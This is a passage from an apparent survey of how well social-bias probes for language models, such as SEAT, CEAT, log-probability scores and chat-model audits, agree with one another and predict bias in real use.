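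The reply changes what counts as a large sample. Suppose that scores vary between templates with variance $\sigma_t^2$, and that single answers vary around their template's score with variance $\sigma_a^2$. An average of N answers, spread evenly over T randomly chosen templates, has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}$$

Collecting more answers to one template reduces the error from variation between answers but not the error from variation between templates, because all the sentences the template generates share one wording. If the standard deviation were 10 points between templates and 50 between answers, 2,000 answers to one template would give a standard error of 10.1 points, while 2,000 answers spread over 20 templates would give 2.5.

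Gan and colleagues measured this effect by drawing 200 answers per model from a collection with 360 templates, which varied the task, the tone and the model's role as well as the wording. The bias score differed from the average of the whole collection by 10.63 points when all 200 answers came from one template, and by 1.86 points when the 200 came from random templates.

But how meaningful an average is depends on the wordings it covers. Gan and colleagues gave each kind of prompt equal weight and say that this does not reflect how often people use them. A tester who wants to describe a model in use needs to know what its users write. A tester who doesn't know this should at least fix the wordings before seeing any results, since choosing them afterwards would make it possible to pick the ones that make a model look good or bad. Testers should also compare models on the same prompts and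 count refusals separately for each wording.

The reply also works better for a chatbot's decisions than for a claim about what a model associates with men and women. If rewording changes the size of a gap but not its direction, an average with a range describes it well. In Seshadri and colleagues' word-filling test, the average of 52.5% looks like an even balance between men and women, but one wording gave 67% and another gave 6%. Such results show how RoBERTa completes particular phrases, but they don't establish a single association.

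## How far the probes agree with one another

Two probes that measure the same bias should agree on where it is strong and where it is weak. Researchers can check this within one model, for example by testing whether both probes show a stronger association for gender and careers than for race and pleasantness. They can also check it across models, by testing whether both probes rank them in the same order. Husse and Spitz took the first approach, and Delobelle and colleagues used both. Both studies appeared in 2022 and gave nearly opposite advice.

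### A coding error that spread

Husse and Spitz rebuilt four tests: SEAT using sentence vectors, Tan and Celis's version of SEAT using the inserted word's vector, CEAT, and the log probability bias score. They ran them on ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and two newer text generators, OPT and BLOOM. The log probability score worked only with BERT. Their eight sets of word lists covered flowers and insects, race, gender (two sets), illness, disability, and race combined with gender (two sets).

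When Husse and Spitz tried to reproduce the published scores for ELMo, they found an error in the code of May and colleagues. ELMo's software expects a list of words, but the code gave it each sentence as a single string. The software treated every character as a word, so SEAT was comparing embeddings of characters. Tan and Celis had reused the code, so their ELMo scores had the same fault. The table shows effect sizes for ELMo as first published and as recalculated by Husse and Spitz. The published CEAT scores come from the run that used the same sentences for every model.

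| Test | SEAT, sentence vector | SEAT, word vector | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 0.42 → 1.18 | 0.01 → 1.24 | 1.35 → 1.32 |
| European-/African-American names, pleasantness | −0.38 → 0.37 | −0.02 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.46 |
| Male/female names, career and family | −0.38 → 1.38 | −0.10 → 1.41 | 1.31 → 1.43 |

Before the correction, CEAT measured a strong career stereotype in ELMo, while both versions of SEAT measured a slight association in the opposite direction. Afterwards, all three scores were close to 1.4. The error may have gone unnoticed for three years because a score near zero looks like a finding of little bias. The flower test could have revealed it, since a score of 0.01 meant that ELMo associated flowers with pleasantness no more than it did insects.

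Husse and Spitz reached a double verdict. The field was in a worse state than researchers had acknowledged, because errors had spread from one study to the next. It was also in a better state than they had expected, because the results became more alike once the errors were gone. The correlations between the corrected tests support the second half of this verdict for ELMo, but much less for BERT:

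| Tests compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT sentence and SEAT word | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SEAT sentence and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| SEAT word and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| SEAT sentence and log probability | – | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| SEAT word and log probability | – | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| CEAT and log probability | – | −0.12 | – | – | – |

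Each correlation is computed from eight pairs of scores, one for each set of word lists, so it must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. All three correlations for ELMo exceed this threshold, but none of the six for BERT do.

The correlation of −0.44 for BERT comes from the two sets that compare white men's names with Black women's names. Their effect sizes were −0.53 and −0.54 with sentence vectors, but 1.49 and 1.38 with word vectors. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of 0.43. The two sets share their names and most of their attribute words, so they hardly count as separate evidence. Still, the two kinds of vector do contradict each other here, with large effects in opposite directions for the same model, names and templates.

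Husse and Spitz also calculated the correlations from significant results only. This raised the correlation between SEAT's sentence version and the log probability score from 0.23 to 0.77 for BERT, but lowered the correlation between the two versions of SEAT from 0.79 to −0.21 for OPT. These figures are hard to trust because the selection leaves few points and removes weak associations on which the tests might have agreed. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports correlations of 0.79 and 0.73 between SEAT and its new measure in two Gemma models, but these call for the same caution because they include only occupations with significant bias.

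Some discrepancies remained after the correction. For BERT, the sentence version of SEAT gave −0.34 for gender and careers in the original results and 1.05 in the replication. Husse and Spitz describe their BERT results as slightly different, which understates this change of 1.39, and suggest that cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model explain the differences. For GPT-2, the word-vector score for illnesses went from 0.77 to −0.90, and they could only guess that the templates or the model version were responsible.

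### Choices within a single probe

Husse and Spitz then varied the design of each test. The log probability score depended heavily on the word lists. To keep the sentences grammatical, Kurita and colleagues had replaced the 50 names of flowers and insects with "flower", "flowers", "insect" and "insects". Husse and Spitz argue that "This tulip is nice" is as grammatical as "This flower is nice". They tested the simplified lists, the full lists, and lists containing only words in BERT's vocabulary.

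| Test | Kurita and colleagues | Simplified | Vocabulary only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gender, career and family | 1.12 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Part of the drop from 0.87 to 0.41 came from turning attribute nouns into adjectives, such as "love" into "lovable". With the nouns, the score was 0.63. The fall to 0.09 is more serious because the test barely detected the flower association once it named actual flowers. Embedding tests were also sensitive to the word lists. CEAT's score for race in BERT was 0.20 with the full lists and −0.22 with the simplified ones. In GPT-2, CEAT's scores for race combined with gender changed sign between the two studies, which Husse and Spitz attribute to using "fried-chicken" where Guo and Caliskan had shortened it to "chicken".

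Replacing names with group terms could remove an effect or reverse it. With word vectors from BERT, the race test gave 0.81 for names and −0.45 for group terms. The group terms were phrases such as "Bosnian American" and "Cape Verdean American". Few writers would describe white Americans in general that way, so the list may represent the group poorly. For gender, Husse and Spitz recommend group terms because the terms carry less information about ethnicity than names do and, they find, give comparable results. The results are comparable in their test of occupations (0.98 for terms and 1.03 for names, again with BERT's word vectors) but not in their test of careers and family (0.18 and 0.47).

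Templates tended to give larger effects than Reddit comments, except in ELMo. With OPT's sentence vectors, the career test gave an effect size of 1.29 in templates and 0.39 in Reddit comments. The Reddit comments still produced more significant results, which Husse and Spitz take as a sign that natural text reveals subtler biases. Sample size is a simpler explanation. They used 1,000 comments per word for SEAT and only a few templates, so much smaller effects could reach significance in the comments. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) also finds bias much easier to detect in swapped sentences than in realistic text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scored 1.0 for swapped sentences and between 0.55 and 0.75 for realistic text.

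Word vectors generally gave larger effects than sentence vectors. When a model splits a word into pieces, the tester must also decide whether to use the first piece, the last or an average. In Husse and Spitz's own figures, this choice changed the results of one of the tests of race combined with gender, although they conclude that it does not seem to matter. BERT's effect size was 1.49 with the average, 1.36 with the first piece and 0.09 with the last. GPT-2's effect sizes, in the same order, were −0.52, 0.83 and −0.28. This test uses names such as "Lakisha" and "Nichelle", which models are likely to split.

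### Templates that should be interchangeable

Delobelle and colleagues looked for the same kind of instability in BERT's associations between gender and professions. They drew 20 random subsets of ten stereotypically male and ten stereotypically female professions. Some subsets should show more bias than others by chance. If two templates measure bias equally well, a subset that scores high with one should also score high with the other.

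One study compared eleven templates, nine of them "bleached". With BERT's sentence vector, only 20 of the 55 correlations between templates were significant, and three of those were negative. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their correlation was −0.07. For "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___", it was −0.48, so subsets that looked more biased with one tended to look less biased with the other.

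Using the vector of the inserted word raised the number of significant correlations from 20 to 34, none of them negative, and the highest reached 0.97. A separate comparison of ways to extract a vector gave a similar result. Four methods based on the word's own vector had correlations of 0.69 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.45 to 0.59 with the sentence vector used in SEAT.

These figures may exaggerate the disagreement. The subsets came from the same lists of professions, so they overlapped and may have differed little in bias. When the true differences are small, random variation lowers the correlation even between two good probes. But this effect cannot explain a significant negative correlation.

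Delobelle and colleagues also tested directly whether the templates were bleached. If a template adds no meaning, BERT should give the possible fillers of the blank the same probabilities as in any other bleached template. They measured the difference with relative entropy, which for two sets of probabilities P and Q is

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets are identical. The table gives the divergence from "This is the ___" for a selection of templates.

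| Template | Intended as | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| It is the ___. | Bleached | 0.05 |
| There is the ___. | Bleached | 0.06 |
| The ___ is a person. | Bleached | 0.17 |
| The ___ is here. | Bleached | 0.22 |
| The ___ is a ___. | Bleached | 0.83 |
| The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills. | Unbleached | 0.72 |
| The ___ is an engineer. | Unbleached | 1.49 |

"The ___ is a ___" diverges more from the reference than the sentence about a nurse's technical skills does, even though it looks empty to a reader. Low divergence does not guarantee that two templates will give similar bias scores. "It is the ___" and "The ___ is a person" are both close to the reference, yet their bias scores had a correlation of −0.48.

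### Whole measures on five models

Delobelle and colleagues next compared complete measures, each with its own templates and word lists. The intrinsic measures were SEAT, two versions of SEAT with word vectors, the log probability score and CrowS-Pairs. The extrinsic measures were BiasInBios, which gives the gap between men and women when a model predicts professions from biographies, and two scores for how a model links pronouns to professions. This time they correlated the scores across five models: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa, a multilingual BERT, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

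The three embedding measures correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.89. The log probability score correlated negatively with all three, at −0.14 to −0.49. With only five models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Two of the 28 correlations did, both between intrinsic measures, and chance alone would produce one or two. A correlation of 0.5 from five models is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.96.

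The largest correlation between an intrinsic and an extrinsic measure was −0.80, between Tan and Celis's version of SEAT and BiasInBios. Delobelle and colleagues say a negative correlation is expected because a higher BiasInBios score means more bias. But a higher SEAT score also means more bias, so if the two measures agreed, the correlation should be positive unless the calculation reversed one of the scales. Delobelle and colleagues conclude that there is no tangible evidence of a link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. This fairly describes their results, but five models are too few to show that there is no link.

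Delobelle and colleagues advise avoiding embedding-based measures where possible and testing models on real tasks. For testers who do want intrinsic measures, they suggest a probability-based one, such as the log probability score, together with Tan and Celis's version of SEAT. Husse and Spitz prefer cosines to the log probability score. The choice of words probably explains much of this disagreement. Delobelle and colleagues studied gender and professions, where a tester can use "he" and "she", to which BERT readily gives measurable probabilities. Husse and Spitz also needed names and flower species so rare that some probabilities were too small for the computer to handle. A probability score may therefore suit tests that use common pronouns but fail on tests that need rare words.

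Measures of the same kind agree more closely. *Constructing Holistic Measures for Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (2023) applied five probability-based scores to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. BERT was the least biased model on all five scores, and RoBERTa was the most biased on all except the CrowS-Pairs score. But the scores used the same sentence pairs, so faults in those pairs could have skewed them all in the same direction.

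### Recovering a bias that researchers planted

Agreement does not show that either probe is right. In *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023) planted biases in BERT so that they would know the right answer. For each of 100 occupations, they chose at random how often it would appear with each gender, ethnicity and religion. They filled 165 templates according to these shares and trained BERT further on the resulting 29,800 sentences. A model might therefore learn that cooks are mostly Hindu, whether or not that matches any real stereotype. They varied how unequal the shares could be and trained five models on each version.

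The table gives the correlation between the planted bias and each measure's score. DirectBias and RIPA find a direction in the embedding space that separates the groups and calculate how far an occupation lies along it. The neighbour test counts how many of the nearest occupations have the same stereotype.

| Measure | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hidden group word | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
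| SEAT | 0.64 | – | – |
| Neighbour test | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| RIPA | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| DirectBias | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

SEAT, which handles only two groups, recovered the gender bias as well as the probabilities did. The measures based on a direction failed for religion, perhaps because a single direction cannot represent four groups. These results are encouraging for intrinsic measures of gender bias, but the experiment made the task easier in two ways. The training had taught BERT to predict hidden group words in similar sentences, which favours the probability measure. For SEAT and the neighbour test, Schröder and colleagues grouped the occupations by stereotype using the planted shares plus some random noise, whereas an ordinary tester has to guess which occupations belong together.

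SEAT was also unstable. Between models trained on the same bias, its scores for single occupations had an average relative difference of 1.36, compared with 0.36 for DirectBias and 0.29 for the probabilities. SEAT's figure was high partly because its scores were small, which inflates relative differences. Its scores also often changed sign, so SEAT can follow the general pattern across many occupations and still give the wrong direction for one of them.

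Schröder and colleagues used the same test sentences for every measure and concluded that this makes measures more compatible. DirectBias and RIPA had a correlation of 0.97 for gender, but their formulas are nearly the same. The correlation between SEAT and DirectBias was only 0.33 on identical sentences, so using the same sentences removes only some of the disagreement.

### Audits that rank chat models

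Recent comparisons use the text that chat models write or the answers they choose. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models with three methods, matching the nationalities and approximate number of prompts as far as possible. The first method used BBQ, a set of questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, such as which man is forgetful when the text mentions only a young man and an elderly man. The second used a language model to judge answers to loaded questions, and the third swapped descriptors and compared the sentiment of the replies. For nationality, the small version of Llama 3.1 ranked last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment.

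Individual answers show why. In one BBQ item, a British friend is rude to guests at a party, and the question is who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question was not answerable. BBQ counts that reply as an error, so the study counts it as bias. The judge's scores could also be odd. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, one model answered "They are competitive", and the judge gave it 7 out of 10, which passed as unbiased. The judge gave Llama's longer answer about historical and social factors a 5, which failed.

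Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten audits of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The audits include descriptor swaps, opinion surveys and free writing. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which for m audits and n models is

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the audits and the average total. W is 1 if all m audits rank the models identically and averages 1/m if the rankings are random. Nearly all the models gave neutral answers on BBQ and a similar test, which left eight audits to compare. One model refused to answer the hiring audit, so the ranking covers nine models. W was 0.07, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance.

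The audits also disagreed about direction. Positive scores in the table follow the stereotype or favour men, and negative ones favour women.

| Audit | What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes a person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rates opinions about work | +0.19 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | −0.37 |
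| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

The results differed more for social class. Models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their free descriptions of people still leaned slightly towards class stereotypes.

Guey and colleagues say that all eight audits detected gender bias, but they tested this with the average absolute score, which chance alone pushes above zero. One of the eight, Discrim-Eval, had an average direction of 0.00. The five audits in the table are better evidence because the direction of each stayed the same in at least 95% of resamples of its questions.

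Rankings can disagree because the models are too similar for a short test to separate. *GenderBench* (2025) found very similar patterns of gender bias in twelve models from six companies. Guey and colleagues tested whether such similarity explained the disagreement by adding six weaker models and calculating each audit's reliability, meaning how well one half of its questions reproduces the ranking from the other half. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between the audits did not recover, so Guey and colleagues favour the explanation that the audits measure different things.

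The rankings alone do not establish that the probes measure different constructs. Two tests that measure exactly the same thing should correlate at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For BiasLab and OpinionQA, even with the weaker models included, that is √(0.22 × 0.13), or about 0.17. Two other audits still had negative reliabilities, so most of these rankings were too noisy to agree whatever they measured. The opposite directions of bias are much stronger evidence of different constructs, because random error would not make models consistently favour women in hiring and follow male stereotypes in descriptions.

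### Which disagreements count against a probe

When two probes measure different constructs, a disagreement between them need not count against either. A model can choose women for jobs and still write stereotyped descriptions of them. Similarly, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, found that models' agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted whether they completed sentences in line with it. Each result is valid for the behaviour tested, but it is a mistake to publish either as the model's bias in general.

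A probe is less credible if its scores follow something other than bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly, and whether benchmarks for different concepts rank them less similarly. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, and that accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

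It counts against a probe if its results change with a choice that has no social meaning, such as using "There is the ___" instead of "The ___ is there", or the first subword piece of "Lakisha" instead of the last. Names and group terms, however, convey different things, so if they give different results, both may be accurate, but the tester can't describe both as the effect of race alone.

Noise makes a probe less suitable for ranking similar models. Adding questions can reduce noise, but it would not fix a probe that measures the wrong thing. Guey and colleagues estimate that to reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring audit would need 38 items instead of 12, and BiasLab would need about 1,000 instead of 32.

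Because of a coding mistake, both versions of SEAT compared the embeddings of characters, and so both showed no career stereotype in ELMo. The mistake discredits the published numbers but not the method, as SEAT's corrected scores for ELMo show. Studies that share code can also share its mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

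## Whether the probes predict behaviour in use

A measure has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome that people care about and can check separately. A school entrance exam has it if pupils with higher marks later do better at the school. A bias probe would have it if models with lower bias scores treated people more equally in use. Two probes can agree even if neither predicts how models treat people in use.

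Researchers and developers use probe scores to choose between models or to show that a remedy for bias works, so it matters whether the scores predict behaviour in use. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five remedies using SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. It also tested the models on ordinary language tasks, but to measure ability rather than bias. One remedy, SentenceDebias, removes the part of each sentence's embedding that lies along directions associated with gender. In GPT-2 it lowered StereoSet's gender score from 62.65 to 56.05, where 50 is ideal, but raised the average size of SEAT's effects from 0.113 to 0.251, where 0 is ideal. A developer with only these scores could not tell whether the remedy would make a product built on GPT-2 any fairer.

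### Matching the probe to the task

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict the bias of programs built on static embeddings. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, altered them to weaken or strengthen their biases, and built a program on each version. Some programs worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and these were tested on WinoBias, a set of sentences that either follow or contradict stereotypes about jobs. Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

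Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in use held for every task, language and type of embedding. The clearest correlation, for pronouns with word2vec, was moderate and positive, but it was absent with fastText. For English hate speech, the gender gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the program catches) correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers altered finished embeddings, and negatively when they altered the training text.

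Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the probe and the tasks had measured different stereotypes. WEAT's standard word lists cover careers and family, or mathematics and art, while WinoBias covers jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and added word lists taken from the task data. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the bias in each task.

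| Task | Standard WEAT lists | Lists from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (WinoBias) | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For pronouns, there was either no correlation or a very strong one, depending on the choice of words. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to alter the embeddings. If they moved "physician" closer to "he", both WEAT and the pronoun program would respond to that change. The result shows that changing these associations affects the task, but not that WEAT could rank embeddings not altered in this way. For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, so associations between single words matter less.

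Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 contextual models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They probed the models with CEAT and a version of Kurita and colleagues' log probability score. They also fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and had those that could generate text continue openings from Wikipedia. For each measure, they calculated how much the scores varied between groups, then correlated the variance on the probes with the variance on the tasks across models.

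| Behaviour | CEAT: gender | CEAT: race | CEAT: religion | Log prob.: gender | Log prob.: race | Log prob.: religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.19 | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.53 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.67 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.58 |

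Better matching also raised CEAT's correlations with the toxicity and hate speech measures. When Cao and colleagues replaced its pleasant and unpleasant words with words typical of toxic and non-toxic comments, eight of the nine correlations rose and the ninth stayed the same. The largest rise was from 0.21 to 0.91, for gender and the toxicity of generated text. Most of the other correlations remained below 0.5.

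Even a high correlation in this study would be limited evidence, because the variance does not show which group fares worst. The two measures could appear to agree even if a model's probe score was worst for Muslims and its generated text was most hostile to Christians.

### The same model with different final layers

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared versions of a single model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies, using either the original biographies or sets edited to reduce bias. They then measured CEAT and how easily a small classifier could extract a person's gender from the model's embeddings.

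Their task score is the correlation, across professions, between the share of women in a profession and the gap between women and men in how often the model recognizes that profession correctly. A score near 1 means that the model does better on whichever gender dominates the profession. Finally, they froze all of each fine-tuned model except the last layer, which chooses the profession, and retrained that layer on the original biographies.

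| Training biographies | CEAT | Ease of extracting gender | Task bias | Task bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by removing some | 0.22 | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating some | 0.29 | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

CEAT was 0.22 for both models, although their task biases were 0.76 and 0.32, so it could not have helped anyone choose between them. Removing biographies had mainly changed how the last layer uses the embeddings, which a probe of the embeddings cannot detect. Most of the bias returned when that layer was retrained on the original data.

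The ease of extracting gender was more informative, especially for pronouns, where it accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, against 25% for CEAT. But Orgad and colleagues had measured it on the same sentences as the task. When Orgad and Belinkov measured it on WinoBias sentences and compared it with bias in predicting professions (*Choose Your Lenses*, 2022), it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation.

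The task scores can also depend on the make-up of the test set. Orgad and Belinkov calculated the gender gap in precision (the share of people labelled with a profession who actually have it) for a RoBERTa model trained on the original biographies. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in each profession was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. Because the model was the same, a probe that predicted one result would have failed to predict the other.

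### Short tests and realistic requests

Predicting a profession from a biography is still a laboratory task. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short tests with texts that people might request from a chatbot. It covered three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, using the same 40 occupations throughout. In the short tests, the model either decided whom a pronoun referred to or continued a fragment such as "accountant is". In the realistic tasks, it wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the job, a profile of an imaginary user with that job, or a paragraph for someone learning English.

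Lum and colleagues classified each text as being about a man or a woman by counting its pronouns. Number the occupations from 1 to n, and let $g_i$ be the share of male results for occupation i minus the share of female results. Two of their three measures are

$$\text{neutrality}=\frac{|g_1|+\dots+|g_n|}{n},\qquad \text{skew}=\frac{g_1+\dots+g_n}{n}$$

A higher neutrality score means more bias, despite the name. A model that made half the jobs always male, such as plumber, and the other half always female, such as nurse, would have a neutrality score of 1 and a skew of 0. The third measure, stereotype, is how closely the results match the gender that dominates each job.

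Of the three Llama models, the 13-billion-parameter one was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures for each of three kinds of text). A model picked at random from the three would have been the least biased in three of the nine on average. Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories does not show that a model will write fair user profiles.

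This is harder to explain by a mismatch of stereotypes, because every test concerned gender and the same occupations. But the tests compared only three models, and the nine comparisons overlap. The short test is also odd, since "accountant is" rarely precedes a gendered word, and the score compares two small probabilities. In the realistic tests, Lum and colleagues generated only 30 texts per occupation with each Llama model. Chance alone would therefore give an average neutrality score of about 0.14, as it does for Sun's score with 30 repetitions.

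Newer models also behave differently from task to task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports stereotype scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 of 0.910 in decision-making, 0.465 in long-form writing and 0.156 in a task about the plausibility of answers.

### Elite surnames and decisions about applicants

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) directly compared models' associations with their decisions, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. In the association test, eight models were given only a surname and divided 100 probability points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. In the decision test, the models scored invented applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared under both an elite and a common surname, with the same qualifications. The table shows five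 of the models.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Extra decision score for elite surnames, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.10 |

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions also hardly differed by surname, so the association score had little bias to predict. The results for each model are more informative. For five of the eight, including Gemini and Claude, Abdullah X ruled out an average effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. A model can therefore link a surname strongly with privilege and still score the applicants almost equally.

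The main test told the models how to weigh each qualification, so surnames could have little effect. Abdullah X also ran a version without these weights, and no model showed a significant advantage for elite surnames after correction for multiple tests. But that version still gave the models clear evidence of each applicant's merit. In the audit of emergency police dispatch, most of the differences appeared in ambiguous calls, so surnames might matter more when the evidence is less clear.

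### Associations that may never reach the user

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (August 2026), Fuentes and Mueller looked for bias inside models whose answers appeared fair. To find a direction for expertise, they averaged a model's embeddings of statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for statements by novices. They then asked 2,000 work-related questions, added a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far the model's embedding lay in that direction. To measure behaviour, they calculated the reading level of the answers from sentence length and word difficulty.

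They tested two sizes of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3. They report that the expertise score varied with race, gender and income, while the reading level varied with income but hardly changed with race or gender. The effect of income shows that the reading-level measure could detect at least some differences in the answers. The differences in expertise score did not always follow familiar prejudices, since the larger Gemma gave high scores to users who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or on a low income.

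The expertise score can be read as a sign of latent risk. When Fuentes and Mueller shifted the smaller Gemma's embeddings along the expertise direction, the share of job candidates it would hire rose from 49.6% to 74.6%. Shifting them the other way lowered the share to 24.8%. A new prompt or further training might therefore let a hidden difference affect decisions. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues found that bias came back when they retrained a model's last layer.

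On the other reading, the score picks up differences that never affect what users see. Fuentes and Mueller pushed the smaller Gemma by five times the average gap between expert and novice statements, so their result does not show that the much smaller effect of a word like "woman" would change a decision. In the hiring test, where only the candidates' names varied, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender. The smaller Gemma's average expertise scores for the four groups were all between 34.9 and 35.1.

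The hiring results therefore don't support a claim of hidden or visible bias. The case for hidden bias in the work-related questions is also uncertain, because the main chart's caption reports no significant differences by gender or race. But reading level is a narrow measure of behaviour that would not detect a patronizing tone or missing advice, so some differences could have reached users without appearing in the results.

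### Which explanations for the weak correlations hold up

Some of the uncertainty comes from the small number of models. Delobelle and colleagues had only five, and Cao and colleagues could use only 12 of their 19 for generated text. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and still found no reliable relationship.

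Retraining the last layers shows that fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour diverge from its probe score. Fine-tuning cannot fully explain the inconsistent correlations, because they also appeared for text that models generated without fine-tuning for the task. Random noise in the task scores also makes a true relationship look weaker. This is a reason to doubt a negative finding, but it is not evidence that the probe is valid.

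The best-supported explanation is that the probe and the task often measure different things. Matching them produced the largest improvements in both static and contextual models, though it did not help with every task. Matching also removes much of a probe's convenience. Katô and Miyao got their strong correlations by taking words from the test set of the task they wanted to predict, and a tester who already has that test set can run the task itself.
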